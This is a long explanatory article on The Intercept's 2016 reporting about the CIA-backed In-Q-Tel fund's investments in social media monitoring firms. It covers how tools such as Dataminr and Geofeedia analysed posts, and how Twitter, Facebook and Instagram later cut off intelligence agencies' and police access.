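# The Intercept's 2016 Reporting on In-Q-Tel's Investments in Social Media Monitoring

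## What did The Intercept report about In-Q-Tel in April 2016?

On 14 April 2016 The Intercept, an American investigative news site, reported that In-Q-Tel had invested in 38 companies without publicity. In-Q-Tel is the non-profit venture fund that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) founded in 1999 to bring commercial technology to US intelligence agencies. Four of the 38 companies, Dataminr, Geofeedia, PATHAR and TransVoyant, made software that mined Twitter and other social media. Lee Fang, who wrote the article, argued that the CIA was putting more effort into collecting what people post online. He also warned that US police departments and businesses were using similar technology, some of it from In-Q-Tel's portfolio companies, to watch activists.

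Fang's document is direct evidence only of In-Q-Tel's investments. An investment does not show that any agency used the product, and even if an agency did use it, that would not show that the agency watched people engaged in lawful speech. What Fang wrote about police and protesters came from other sources.

The document was a brochure for In-Q-Tel's fourteenth annual CEO Summit, held in San Jose, California, from 23 to 25 February 2016. The Intercept posted eleven pages of it as *In-Q-Tel CEO Summit* (2016), and most carry a notice against further distribution. At the summit, the heads of companies that In-Q-Tel has backed present their products to an audience that includes senior intelligence officials. The speakers that year included James Comey, then FBI director, and Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense. According to a companion article in The Intercept (2016), published six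 days earlier, a source told the site about the gathering through SecureDrop, a system for contacting journalists anonymously. The Intercept tried to attend but could not get in.

### How In-Q-Tel works

An ordinary venture capital fund buys stakes in young companies, known as its portfolio companies, and hopes that a few will grow enough to make up for the failures. In-Q-Tel also buys stakes, but it judges itself mainly by what its staff call "pilots and adoptions". A pilot is a trial of a product by people inside the US government, and an adoption is a decision to keep using it. The fund's chief executive, Steve Bowsher, told Fortune in 2025 that making money was welcome but not the main goal.

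In *In-Q-Tel*, a law journal article critical of the arrangement, Reinert (2013) described how the fund invests. An office inside the CIA, the In-Q-Tel Interface Center, sends the fund unclassified descriptions of problems the agency wants to solve. In-Q-Tel then looks for companies whose products might fit. It can buy a stake in a company or pay for a "work program", in which the company adapts its product to intelligence needs, and it typically does both. Reinert cited the example of an antenna that the CIA would need at half its present size. A stake suggests that somebody saw a possible use for a product. The brochure does not show which companies had work programs, so readers cannot tell from it which products In-Q-Tel paid to have adapted.

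In-Q-Tel is legally independent of the CIA. Damian Paletta examined how independent it is in practice in The Wall Street Journal's *CIA’s Venture-Capital Firm, Like Its Sponsor, Operates in Shadows* (2016), published on 30 August, four months after Fang's article. He found that In-Q-Tel ran almost all its investment decisions by the CIA, which was also its main source of money. Fang's headline described the CIA itself as "investing" in firms that mine tweets. That wording is loose about legal ownership, but it is a fair description of whose money and priorities were involved.

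In-Q-Tel's finances are only partly public. People familiar with them told the Journal that the fund used at least $120 million of public money a year. It had made about 325 investments since its founding, more than 100 of them unannounced. Nine years later, German (2025) wrote in the Fortune article *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril* that In-Q-Tel had helped launch more than 800 companies, held roughly $1 billion in assets and received about $100 million a year from taxpayers. German estimated from 25 years of the fund's tax filings that it had invested at least $1.8 billion in total. In-Q-Tel would not discuss the estimate. The fund earns returns that it can reinvest, but Sherwood News calculated that it would have run a loss in 12 of 13 years without government grants.

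### Why so many investments were unpublicized

In-Q-Tel states on its website that it announces most of the companies in which it invests, and that leaving some unannounced is common practice among investors. The Journal's figures are consistent with that. People familiar with the arrangements told Paletta that investments go unannounced for national security reasons or because a start-up wants to keep its ties to intelligence agencies quiet. An unannounced company is therefore not necessarily a surveillance firm, and the unpublicized list included a maker of skin-care products. The practice has continued; The Washington Times (2025) reported that hundreds of the fund's investments remained secret when it reached its 800th.

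In October 2012, a public records request titled *In-Q-Tel Investments* (Stanton, 2012) asked the CIA to name every recipient of In-Q-Tel money and give approximate amounts. The agency eventually rejected the request as too vague, burdensome or otherwise impossible to process. The Journal's list was incomplete, since The Memory Hole 2, a small website that preserved a copy of it, counted 234 identifiable companies out of more than 300. Fang's 38 companies, the unpublicized ones in one summit's brochure, were well under half of the more than 100 unannounced investments the Journal counted.

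The CIA's inspector general reviews In-Q-Tel, which also reports to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. But The Intercept pointed out that the committee often works through classified briefings.

Paletta's main concern was conflicts of interest. Nearly half of In-Q-Tel's trustees had a financial connection to a company the fund had backed. In one case, a retired general, Charles Boyd, sat on the boards of both In-Q-Tel and a virtual reality start-up, Forterra Systems, and recommended the investment that In-Q-Tel made in 2007. He told the Journal that he took no part in the decision. A CIA spokesman defended the safeguards, and In-Q-Tel's position was that it needs trustees with industry ties to find good technology, which may well be right. But taxpayers cannot check for such ties at a company whose name the fund withholds, so secrecy is a problem even when the company does not monitor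 social media.

### What is in the table

Fang's article included a table of the 38 companies, titled "Unpublicized In-Q-Tel Portfolio Companies". Its one-line descriptions match those in the brochure. The Intercept selected the companies itself, since the brochure lists announced and unannounced companies together.

Most of the 38 companies had nothing obvious to do with social media. Rocket Lab launched small satellites, Kymeta made satellite antennas, Voltaiq analysed battery data, and Soft Robotics built flexible grippers. Several firms sold cybersecurity software, and others, such as Docker and Databricks, sold general tools for running programs or processing large amounts of data. Software like Databricks' could process tweets as easily as any other data, but the table doesn't show that anyone used it that way.

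Only some of the 38 companies monitored social media, but the headlines could lead readers to conclude wrongly that In-Q-Tel had secretly funded 38 social media monitoring companies. Fang's headline mentioned only firms that mine "Your Tweets and Instagram Photos", although the line beneath it specified "several" of the 38. Truthdig's *New Document Shows the CIA Is Investing in Data-Mining Firms* mentioned only data mining and surveillance in its headline and summary, so readers had to reach the passage it quoted from Fang to learn that the portfolio was broader. Zarya's (2016) *These Hot Tech Companies Are in the CIA’s Secret Investment Portfolio*, published in Fortune the next day, showed the range better, with separate headings for data analytics, social media mining and data center infrastructure.

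The entries for the four companies that Fang singled out were short:

| Company | Description | Marked "Contract" | At the summit | Reply to The Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataminr | "Situational awareness and analysis at the speed of social media" | Yes | Exhibitor | None |
| Geofeedia | "Location-based social media monitoring platform" | Yes | Chief executive on the agenda | None |
| PATHAR | "Channel-specific social media analytics platform" | Yes | Chief executive on the agenda | None |
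| TransVoyant | "Live predictive intelligence platform" | No | Chief executive on the agenda | Confirmed an investment |

TransVoyant's description does not mention social media. Fang included the company because it advertised that it could monitor Twitter for "gang incidents" and threats to journalists. He also wrote that all four firms presented at the summit. This is only loosely true of Dataminr, which appears on the floor plan of the technology exhibition but has no talk on the agenda.

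Companies like these depend on access to social media posts. Fang noted that Dataminr licensed a stream of data directly from Twitter. Twitter's complete real-time stream of public tweets is called the "firehose". Companies can also get posts through an API, an interface that lets outside software retrieve a platform's data. In both cases, the platform sets the terms and can cut off a customer's access.

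The "Contract" column is the hardest part of the table to interpret. The word appears beside 17 of the 38 companies, including Dataminr, Geofeedia and PATHAR, and Fang did not explain it. The column is not in the text of the brochure, so The Intercept presumably added it from another source. The mark plausibly refers to contracts with the US government. Rocket Lab has the mark, and Neas (2018), in *What lies inside Rocket Lab's secret US military contracts?*, found a federal procurement record of a September 2015 contract worth $99,964 between the company and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

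One match out of 17 is weak support, however. TransVoyant has no mark, yet Fang wrote that a team from the company had worked with the US military in Afghanistan. That work may have come through another contractor, or the column may mean something else, such as an agreement with In-Q-Tel. Even if the column refers to government contracts, it doesn't give the agency, date or product. The DARPA contract was for a system that automatically ends a rocket's flight for safety. The mark beside Geofeedia or PATHAR is therefore not evidence that the CIA had bought social media monitoring from them.

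### Fang's evidence that the CIA wanted social media data

Fang had better evidence for the CIA's general interest in social media than for its use of any particular product. Much of the evidence was already public.

He drew first on a speech that David Cohen, then the CIA's deputy director, gave at Cornell University on 17 September 2015. In the prepared text, *Deputy Director Cohen Delivers Remarks on CIA of the Future at Cornell* (2015), Cohen called the Islamic State's use of Twitter a prime example of the malign use of technology, but added that the group's posts about its own activities had real intelligence value, especially in the aggregate. "Information does not have to be secret to be valuable," he said. He argued that free information lets the agency save its risky and expensive human spying for questions that nothing else can answer.

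Cohen also described the Directorate of Digital Innovation, which was due to start work on 1 October 2015 as the agency's first new directorate since 1963. It would oversee the Open Source Enterprise, the CIA unit that collects and analyses publicly available information, and open an office in Silicon Valley to find commercial technology, building on the agency's experience with In-Q-Tel. Fang reported that the directorate was working closely with the fund. This is good evidence that the CIA wanted to read social media and looked to private companies for the technology to do it. However, social media took up only a few paragraphs of the speech, which dealt mostly with human spying, the new directorate and the diversity of the agency's workforce.

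Fang left out another statement from the same speech, in which Cohen said that the CIA collects only foreign intelligence and does not collect inside the United States to learn about the domestic activities of US citizens. An official's assurance proves little by itself, but this one is relevant to whether the CIA was buying tools to watch American protesters, because every example of social media collection that Cohen gave was foreign. Fang's warning about protesters concerned police departments and companies that bought from the same suppliers, so it did not depend on the CIA watching protesters itself.

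In a 2012 paper, Bruce Lund, a senior member of In-Q-Tel's technical staff, wrote that government agencies increasingly needed to monitor social media to keep track of "erupting political movements, crises, epidemics, and disasters". Besides investing in companies that did research on social media, In-Q-Tel did its own at Lab41, its technology laboratory in Silicon Valley. In February 2016, Lab41 published an article on predicting a Twitter user's location from the locations of the user's friends. Another Lab41 project tested whether neural networks could sort tweets about a topic into positive, negative and neutral, a technique called sentiment analysis.

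In-Q-Tel had also been announcing investments in such companies for years. In 2009 the fund partnered with Visible Technologies, which identified influential "positive" and "negative" authors on a given subject across many platforms. About a year later it invested in NetBase, which analysed social media, and Recorded Future, which monitored the web to predict events. Fang named four more companies and reported that the fund had not publicized its investments in them.

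He went further and suggested that a "recent wave" of investments showed the CIA speeding up. The brochure cannot support that, because it is a list of names from a single month, with no investment dates. Its welcome message refers to "new and veteran portfolio companies", so In-Q-Tel could have bought into some of the 38 companies years earlier. The CIA may still well have been speeding up, and Cohen's speech points that way.

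### What the companies confirmed and what the brochure leaves out

Dataminr, Geofeedia and PATHAR did not respond to repeated requests for comment. Heather Crotty, TransVoyant's director of marketing, confirmed that In-Q-Tel had invested in the company but could not say how extensive the relationship was. She said the fund does not disclose the financial terms of its investments. Carrie Sessine, In-Q-Tel's vice president for external affairs, declined an interview, saying the fund does not give them. The Intercept noted that In-Q-Tel officials had given interviews before. By August, the fund's chief executive, Christopher Darby, was speaking to the Journal.

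Russ Lebovitz, chief executive of the skin-care company Skincential Sciences, was the most forthcoming person on the list. He said that In-Q-Tel had approached him because his product could lift DNA from normal skin, and that he did not know what the CIA intended to do with it. His account and Crotty's confirm two of the entries from inside the companies. They also suggest that a portfolio company may be able, or willing, to say little about the customer funding it.

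The brochure does not give the sums invested in any of the 38 companies it names, the size of In-Q-Tel's stakes or the dates it bought them. The closest thing to evidence of use is a general statistic that agencies "ultimately" pilot 70 percent of portfolio companies' technologies. At that rate, it would be surprising if no agency ever tried any of the four social media products, and a pilot of Dataminr for intelligence agencies did later come to light. But the figure covers more than 300 investments of every kind, the brochure does not identify the products or agencies involved, and a pilot is only a trial. The brochure has no information about whose posts anyone searched, in which country or for what purpose, and no record of the CIA using any of these products on anyone.

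## How did the four companies' tools analyse social media posts?

Dataminr detected events as they happened, and Geofeedia picked out posts by location and scored their mood. PATHAR mapped the connections between accounts, while TransVoyant combined posts with data from satellites and other sensors. In their sales material and interviews, the companies explained what the tools were for but seldom gave the exact calculations.

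### Dataminr: detecting events

Dataminr's software searched the firehose for signs that something had happened and sent customers a short alert. This kind of event detection usually starts by grouping posts that arrive within minutes of each other, use similar words and appear to come from the same place. The software then compares the size of the group with the usual number of posts for that place and time of day.

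Suppose a city district normally produces two tweets mentioning smoke or fire every ten minutes, and then produces nine in ten minutes. If people post independently of each other, chance alone would produce nine or more in only about one ten-minute period out of 4,200, so there is probably a fire. But a system that monitors 10,000 such districts around the clock makes 1.44 million comparisons a day, and chance alone would produce about 340 false bursts. Reposting makes the problem worse, since one rumour can produce hundreds of similar tweets.

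A burst therefore needs a second check before it becomes an alert. Software or an analyst can check whether the posts come from unconnected accounts, include original photographs, and match reports from local news or emergency services.

Demonstrations, like fires, produce bursts of posts. The Intercept (2020) pointed out that the value of Dataminr's filtering depends on who pays for it, because a newspaper looking for breaking news has a different agenda from a bank or the FBI. An alert about a march could help a reporter cover it or a police department watch it.

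### Geofeedia: selecting posts by location

Geofeedia's customers drew a polygon on a map, and pins appeared for the geotagged posts inside it, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Geofeedia Leverages Social Media Data*. A geotag is a location that a user's phone or app attaches to a post. The polygon's boundary is called a geofence. To check whether a post falls inside it, software can draw a straight line from the post's coordinates to the edge of the map and count how many times the line crosses the boundary. An odd number means the post came from inside.

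Poynter (2012) reported on Geofeedia when it opened to the public, describing it as a way for journalists to find people at the scene of an event without guessing the right search terms. In a later feature sheet for public safety customers, *Features Overview*, Geofeedia offered to record all posts from chosen places and send an alert when a particular keyword or username appeared. A function called "Influencers" let a customer look up one person's location-tagged posts across several networks, along with the accounts that person interacted with most. A customer who began by searching a place could therefore end up with a partial record of one person's movements.

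A geofence misses most posts because few carry a location, a limitation that Columbia Journalism Review also noted for reporters. *Geolocation Prediction in Twitter Using Social Networks* (Jurgens, Finnethy and colleagues, 2015) reported that fewer than 1 percent of tweets did. At that rate, if people at a march sent 5,000 tweets, a geofence would show fewer than 50 of them. Instagram helped fill the gap by giving Geofeedia access to all public posts with their location data, according to MIT Technology Review's *How do we stop our social feeds from being spied on*. A geofence also collects posts from everyone in the area who shares a location, including residents and people waiting for a bus.

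### Estimating the locations that users do not share

In-Q-Tel's laboratory, Lab41, worked on a way around this limit. It posted its code on GitHub as Lab41's *Geo-Inferencing in Twitter [Soft-Boiled]*, which was closed to changes in December 2017. One of its programs learned which words were typical of which places. Another, called spatial label propagation, relied on people's tendency to talk online with others who live nearby.

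Spatial label propagation starts with users who have at least three geotagged posts, and treats users who mention each other as friends. It places each remaining user at the median location of their friends. If a user has four friends in Oakland and one in London, the median is in Oakland, whereas an average would move the estimate toward London. The program repeats the process several times, using newly located users to locate their friends.

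In *Geotagging One Hundred Million Twitter Accounts with Total Variation Minimization*, Compton, Jurgens and Allen (2014) tested a closely related method with funding from IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. They built a network of 111 million users and searched for the locations that minimised the total distance between linked users, giving more weight to pairs who mentioned each other often. They did not assign locations to users whose friends were too widely scattered.

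The method located 101.8 million users, who had sent about 82 percent of the tweets in the sample. To measure the error, the researchers hid the known locations of some users and compared them with the estimates. Half of the estimates were within 6.38 km of the true location, and about 90 percent of those matched to a city were in the right one. The mean error was 289 km because some estimates were very far off. The median error was 5.34 km for users whom the algorithm could place in its first round, and 233 km for the small group it could place only in the fifth round, mostly from friends whose own locations were estimates.

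These figures may be too favourable for ordinary use. David Jurgens, a co-author of the 2014 paper, led the comparison of nine such methods published a year later. He and his colleagues tested them under the same conditions and found that accuracy in realistic use was often much lower than in the original experiments. The number of posts that a trained model could locate also halved every four months as Twitter's users changed. At that rate, the model could locate only an eighth as many posts after a year, so a company would have to keep retraining it.

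Compton and colleagues wrote that their method could not estimate a user's movement within a city. It could suggest that someone lived in Baltimore, but could not place them at a protest on a particular street. It could still separate local accounts from distant ones in a search for a protest hashtag, even if their users had never shared a location. Dataminr sold something similar, and its *Geospatial Analysis Application* (2016) advertised estimated locations for more than half of public tweets.

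### Scoring sentiment

Geofeedia also scored the mood of the posts it found. According to The Intercept, Lee Guthman, an executive at the company, told the reporter John Knefel that its technology attached "positive and negative points" to certain phrases and measured the "proximity of words to certain words". Guthman did not give the list of phrases or points, but an invented example shows how such a method works.

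Suppose the list gives "shot" −3 points, "fight" −2, "justice" +1, "peacefully" +2, "lovely" +2, "great" +2 and "burn it all down" −5. Any phrase within three words of "police" counts double. In the first tweet in the table, "shot" comes right after "police", so it subtracts six points instead of three. "Fight" subtracts another two, and "justice" and "peacefully" together add three.

| Invented tweet | Score | What the writer means |
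|---|---|---|
| "Police shot my neighbour. Tonight we fight for justice, peacefully." | −5 | Come to a peaceful protest |
| "Lovely night to get gassed. Great work, police." | +6 | I am furious with the police |
| "Someone yelled 'burn it all down'. We told him to leave." | −5 | We do not want violence |

The ironic tweet gets the best score, although its writer is the angriest of the three. The tweet rejecting violence gets the same score as a call to protest, because the method counts a quoted phrase as if the writer meant it. Longer word lists and better rules would fix some of these errors. But people keep inventing new jokes and slang, and *Social Media Monitoring*, a guide by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, warns that police may misread song lyrics, inside jokes and other harmless language.

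Police wanted more than sentiment from such tools. The *Managing Threats Project Report*, on British policing of protests, found that police mainly searched for "threat words" such as "knife" and "flares", estimated attendance, and looked for influencers and organisers. They analysed the crowd's mood less often. Searching for threat words has the same weakness as Guthman's points, since "no flares, please" also contains one.

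The neural networks in Lab41's sentiment project learned from labelled tweets instead of following a fixed list. One type that Lab41 tried, the convolutional network, looks for patterns in short runs of words, so it can learn that "not great" is negative even though "great" is positive. The project focused on sentiment toward a specific topic, which matters for protests because a tweet can be positive about a march but hostile to the police, and a single overall score hides the difference.

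Other researchers showed that this was feasible. Müller and colleagues (2017), in *TopicThunder at SemEval-2017 Task 4*, built a two-layer convolutional network for the same task and trained it partly on many tweets with rough, automatic labels. It came fourth in an international competition. However, good performance on labelled tweets shows only that the software recognises opinions, not that those opinions predict what anyone will do.

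### Could Geofeedia predict violence?

Guthman went further and said that Geofeedia could predict the potential for violence at Black Lives Matter protests from the location and sentiment of tweets alone. The Intercept reported no test results to support this claim. Geofeedia's feature sheet has "Predict" in a heading, but the listed features only search, record, sort and measure posts.

One problem is that real threats are rare, so even accurate software can flag mostly harmless posts. Suppose 10 out of 100,000 posts about protests are real threats, and the software catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the harmless posts. That would be very good for a word list. The software would find nine threats but also flag about 1,000 harmless posts. Fewer than 1 percent of the flagged posts would be real threats, so for each one, police would look at more than a hundred people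 who had done nothing but post. To make even half the flags correct, the software could wrongly flag only about one harmless post in 11,000.

Guthman could fairly reply that he was talking about whole protests, not single posts, and that a larger share of warnings about protests would be correct. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 protests turn violent, and that the software catches 45 of them and wrongly flags 10 percent of the peaceful ones. About a third of its 140 warnings would then be correct, which might be useful to a police commander. The other 95 would concern peaceful protests, where a large police presence has its own drawbacks. Guthman did not give the error rates needed to judge how useful the warnings would be.

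Mood is also a doubtful signal. *Analysis of BlackLivesMatter social media content points to the power of positivity* (University of Washington, 2022) describes how researchers used a neural model to study emotions in tweets about Black Lives Matter after a police officer killed George Floyd in 2020. Anger and sadness in tweets with supportive hashtags peaked before the first weekend of protests. Positive emotions then became the most common for the rest of the month, and there were more positive tweets closer to the protests. The study did not test Guthman's method, but if protesters are often angry before they march and hopeful while they march, anger in their tweets is weak evidence that they will be violent.

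Others made promises similar to Geofeedia's. *Future Protest Made Risky* (Grill, 2021) examined the wider field of research and products for predicting civil unrest from social media, and described its practices as often opaque. Outsiders cannot judge a forecast without knowing how many earlier ones were wrong.

### PATHAR: mapping networks of association

PATHAR's product, Dunami, analysed connections between people. The Intercept cited an investigation by the news organisation Reveal that found the FBI used Dunami to look for "networks of association, centers of influence and potential signs of radicalization". Neither account gives PATHAR's formulas, but network analysis has standard ones.

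An analyst treats each account as a point and draws a line between two accounts that interact, for example by replying to each other. Imagine seven accounts. Ana, Ben and Cal all reply to each other, and so do Eve, Finn and Gus. Dee exchanges replies only with Cal and Eve:

- Ana, Ben and Cal form one tight group.
- Eve, Finn and Gus form another.
- Dee is the only link between them.

A simple measure of influence is the number of connections. Cal and Eve have the most, with three each, while Dee has two. Another measure, betweenness, counts how often an account lies on the shortest path between two others. Dee ranks first on this measure because all nine paths between the two groups run through her, while Cal and Eve are each on eight. So the account that the software labels a "center of influence" can depend on which formula the company picked.

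Neither formula shows why people are connected. Dee could be organising both groups, a reporter interviewing them, or a critic who argues with everyone. The *Managing Threats Project Report* found that police did not always clearly distinguish influencers from organisers. Network mapping also includes people who have posted nothing of interest. If police suspect Cal, Ana and Ben appear on the map only because they talk to him. An analyst can correct such mistakes by reading the conversations, but will read a smaller share of them as the network grows.

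### TransVoyant: combining posts with other data

TransVoyant combined many kinds of data. The Intercept reported that the company's work with the US military in Afghanistan brought together data from satellites, radar, reconnaissance aircraft and drones. To combine such data with tweets, software has to match them by time and place, for example by linking a tweet about smoke at a port to a satellite image of the port.

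The gain from combining sources can be large. Suppose that fires break out at a port on one day in 1,000. A burst of tweets about smoke is 20 times as likely on a day with a fire as on a day without one, and a hot spot in a satellite image is 50 times as likely. With the tweets alone, the chance of a fire is about 2 percent. With both, it rises to about 50 percent, because the two ratios multiply. The calculation only works if the sources are independent. Satellite images do not depend on what people tweet, so they add new evidence, but a second batch of tweets repeating the first would add very little.

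Combining data works better for fires, ships and troop movements than for protests, because a satellite or drone may confirm that a crowd has gathered but not what its members intend. Analysts must judge intentions mostly from the posts, which can be misread.

### How much of Dataminr's work did people do?

In October 2020, The Intercept's *Twitter Surveillance Startup Targets Communities of Color for Police* cited four anonymous sources with direct knowledge of Dataminr's work. Two of them said that people did most of the monitoring by scrolling through tweets, although Dataminr presented itself as an artificial intelligence company. "They kept saying 'the algorithm' was doing everything," one said, but "it was actually mostly humans."

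According to the sources, staff called "Domain Experts" set up keyword searches for particular streets, neighbourhoods and housing projects, many of them home mainly to people of colour. A search for a street name would return any public tweet that mentioned it. One source recalled being told, during a trial with the city of Chicago, to search Twitter for entertainment news on the city's North Side but for crime on its South Side. It is unclear whether the city had asked for this. Dataminr also had a tool that estimated users' locations from their past tweets, though a source said it did not necessarily have "any degree of accuracy".

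Staff also looked for "possible gang members" without a definition of the term. One source said they went by hashtags, apparent gang signs and weapons in photographs. Another described a loop in which staff searched with biased keywords, police tweeted about the crimes, and Dataminr then picked up those tweets as new events. Searching one area more than another would create a similar bias, since staff would find more crime there even if it were equally common in both.

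Dataminr rejected "in the strongest possible terms" any suggestion that its alerts were related to users' race or ethnicity. It said 97 percent of its alerts came "purely" from AI, and that all customers of First Alert, its product for government, had access to the same alerts. It also said First Alert did not identify signs of gang association. A spokesperson did not deny that staff searched particular areas, and did not say what share of the alerts for police came purely from AI.

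Dataminr's figure and the sources' account could both be true. If police alerts made up only 4 percent of Dataminr's alerts, people could have produced three-quarters of the police alerts and the company's overall figure would still be 97 percent. The sources were anonymous and may have seen only part of the company, but they described specific searches and instructions.

### What language models changed

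By 2026, such companies could use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for much of this work. A language model processes a post as a whole instead of adding up points, so it can usually recognise that "Great work, police" is sarcastic, or that a writer is quoting someone else. It can also translate posts and condense hundreds of them into a short report. Software can now do the job that Dataminr's staff did by scrolling, and for far more posts than people could read.

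On a sponsored page for Dataminr's *The Buyer’s Guide to Autonomous Real-Time Intelligence Platforms*, the company advertises that its First Alert Advanced product "corroborates, contextualizes, and predicts events". The page gives no error rates, but it lists "hallucination risk" among the technical criteria that government buyers should consider. A hallucination is a statement that a model produces without any basis in its data. In a police alert, for example, a model might turn three vague posts about a man holding something into a report of an armed man.

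Language models that read posts more accurately still have the older problems. If someone tells a model to look for crime on the South Side and entertainment on the North Side, its results will be as skewed as those of human staff, and it will produce more of them. Real threats are also still rare. If a language model wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of the harmless posts in the earlier illustration, instead of 1 percent, police would still get about 100 false flags along with nine real ones.

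## Which government agencies lost access to the tools, and which kept it?

In 2016 the CIA lost its trial of Dataminr, and police using Geofeedia lost its Twitter, Facebook and Instagram feeds. Dataminr also ended direct access for fusion centers, where local, state and federal agencies pool information about suspected threats. The platforms drove these decisions because they controlled the data. But that same year the Pentagon and the FBI announced plans to buy Dataminr licences, and by 2026 the company had a contract that could cover the whole Defense Department.

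### Twitter ends the CIA's trial of Dataminr

On 8 May 2016 The Wall Street Journal reported that Twitter had stopped US intelligence agencies from using Dataminr. The agencies had gained access after In-Q-Tel invested in the company, according to *Twitter Bars Intelligence Agencies From Using Analytics Service* (Stewart and Maremont, 2016). In-Q-Tel had arranged a pilot, which had recently ended. By then Dataminr had been serving the government for two years.

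The pilot is the best public evidence that an In-Q-Tel social media investment led an agency to use the product. The link to In-Q-Tel came from one anonymous person, but a senior intelligence official confirmed the cutoff, and the CIA's director later said publicly that he did not dispute the Journal's account. The alerts that officials described concerned terrorist attacks, mostly abroad, so the pilot is not evidence that the CIA monitored lawful speech in the United States.

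CNBC's *Why Twitter chose to do battle with the CIA*, from the same week, identified the customer as the CIA's Open Source Enterprise. The dispute began as early as September 2015, when Dataminr started turning the free pilot into a paid contract. Twitter then used a clause in its contract with Dataminr to veto the sale. The Intercept published its article seven months after the dispute began, so the article cannot have started it.

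The veto worked because Dataminr was the only company that Twitter allowed both to receive the full stream of public tweets and to sell it to clients, so the agencies could not get the same service from a competitor. They lost software that searched every public tweet for them within minutes. They could still read public tweets, and Twitter still answered legal demands for information about its users, including more than 5,000 from US authorities in 2015.

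Twitter said that nothing had changed. *Twitter Has Cut Off Real-Time Alerts to U.S. Spy Agencies* (Mount, 2016) reports that a representative told Fortune the company had "never authorized" anyone to sell its data to a government or intelligence agency for surveillance. That is hard to reconcile with two years of service to intelligence agencies, unless Twitter did not regard the pilot as surveillance or had not been enforcing its rule. Twitter would not tell the Journal how the arrangement came about or why it ended.

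The intelligence official thought Twitter was worried about the "optics" of seeming too close to spy agencies. Similarly, Peter Swire, a law professor and privacy expert, said that American technology companies no longer wanted to look like an arm of the intelligence community after Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, revealed the extent of US electronic surveillance in 2013. Twitter may have been protecting both its reputation and its users.

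### The officials' case for access

Officials argued that Dataminr's alerts were valuable and that Twitter was treating the government worse than its commercial customers. The senior official called Dataminr's service "an extremely valuable tool". Dataminr had alerted intelligence agencies to the November 2015 Paris attacks shortly after they began, and the company said it had notified clients of the March 2016 Brussels attacks ten minutes before the news media reported them.

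John Inglis, the NSA's deputy director until 2014, told the Journal that it was "hypocritical" to sell the data to private companies while denying it to the government. John Brennan, then the CIA's director, made a milder complaint to the Senate intelligence committee in June. *CIA Director Is 'Disappointed' in Twitter and Dataminr* (Wieczner, 2016) reports that he said he was disappointed that American companies did not cooperate more, and that the CIA would have to use "other capabilities" instead.

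In September the dispute came up before the Senate Armed Services Committee, chaired by John McCain. Michael Rogers, the NSA's director, said he was "perplexed" that Twitter would sell the information to businesses and not to his agency. "So shame on them," McCain replied. According to AFP's *NSA chief 'perplexed' that Twitter won't share key data* (2016), McCain said that Dataminr had alerted clients minutes before the Brussels attacks, and that the withheld information "literally could prevent attacks".

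McCain overstated what the alerts could do. According to the Journal, Dataminr was ten minutes ahead of the news media, but tweets about an explosion come after it, so the alerts could not have prevented the first attack. Ten minutes could still matter a great deal to an embassy deciding whether to lock its doors, or to officials looking for a second attacker.

The complaint about unequal treatment is stronger. RT, a Russian state-owned news outlet, said it still had Dataminr, and a columnist in the Journal wrote that Russian intelligence therefore had full access to alerts the CIA could not get. RT's subscription does not show that Russian spies used it, but Twitter's rule depended on what customers did with the alerts, which Twitter could not easily check. Twitter's best answer, which civil-liberties groups also gave, was that governments have powers over the people they read about that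 banks and newspapers lack.

### Geofeedia loses its data

On 11 October 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of California published records on Geofeedia. It had sent public records requests to 63 law enforcement agencies in the state and received thousands of pages. Of the 52 agencies that had replied, 21 used social media monitoring tools and 13 had used Geofeedia, according to The Washington Times (2016). Geofeedia claimed in a sales email to have more than 500 law enforcement and public safety clients, but the California records could confirm only a small part of that number.

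The records also contained emails in which Geofeedia told police about its special access to data. Cagle (2016), in *Facebook, Instagram, and Twitter Provided Data Access for a Surveillance Product*, described three separate arrangements:

| Platform | What Geofeedia received | What the platform did |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Public posts through its API, with any location that users had attached | Ended access on 19 September 2016 |
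| Facebook | A ranked feed of public posts about a chosen topic, hashtag, event or place | Ended access on 19 September 2016 |
| Twitter | Searches of its database of public tweets, through a subsidiary, but not the firehose | Added contract terms in February 2016, later sent a cease-and-desist letter, and suspended access on 11 October |

Facebook and its subsidiary Instagram acted after the ACLU privately told them what it had found. Twitter at first tried to keep Geofeedia as a customer under stricter terms. It sent the cease-and-desist letter after learning that Geofeedia was still promoting its product in July as a way to monitor protests, but did not suspend the company's commercial access until the morning the ACLU went public.

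Twitter was the last to act, even though it was the only one of the three with a public rule against surveillance by developers. Facebook relied on a different rule, and a spokesman said Geofeedia had used the data in ways that "exceeded the purposes for which they were provided", according to Government Technology's *ACLU Concerns Over Police Surveillance*. The topic feed was meant for media companies and brands. Facebook also pointed out that Geofeedia had received only posts that people had chosen to make public.

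These records are much better evidence of protest monitoring than anything in In-Q-Tel's brochure. In an October 2015 email, a Geofeedia representative told police in Riverside that the product had covered the Ferguson protests "with great success". Those protests began after a police officer killed Michael Brown, a Black teenager, near St. Louis in August 2014. Cagle wrote that police in Oakland and Baltimore had used Geofeedia to monitor protests, and that the company's marketing materials could lead police to treat activist groups as "overt threats".

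The Baltimore example also shows why police wanted the tool. In April 2015, riots broke out after the funeral of Freddie Gray, a Black man who had died of a spinal injury after police arrested him. Reuters' *Police Used Facebook, Twitter Data to Track Protesters* (2016) described a Geofeedia case study in which a detective sergeant said the company had alerted police to chatter from a local high school. Officers then stopped "kids with backpacks full of rocks", in Reuters' paraphrase. If the account is accurate, the software may have prevented injuries. But the account comes from a sales document, which would be unlikely to mention students whose posts police read for no good reason.

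Police could still search public posts on each platform by hand after Geofeedia lost the feeds. Geofeedia could have tried to copy posts automatically from the platforms' websites, but the platforms' terms prohibited that. The company said it would keep talking to both the ACLU and law enforcement, according to Motherboard's *Facebook, Instagram, Twitter Block Tool For Cops To Surveil You*. In November, the Chicago Tribune reported that Geofeedia had cut about half of its staff.

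### Fusion centers lose Dataminr

The ACLU of California then found, through another records request, that the Joint Regional Intelligence Center, the fusion center for the Los Angeles area, had been using Dataminr's Geospatial Analysis Application. Staff could use it to search billions of current and past tweets by keyword and location, and could set it to focus on journalists or organisations. The ACLU's *Twitter Cuts Off Fusion Spy Centers’ Access to Social Media Surveillance Tool* (2016) adds that Dataminr had told Los Angeles police how they could customise its products to track protests. A company brochure used the monitoring of a student protest as a selling point.

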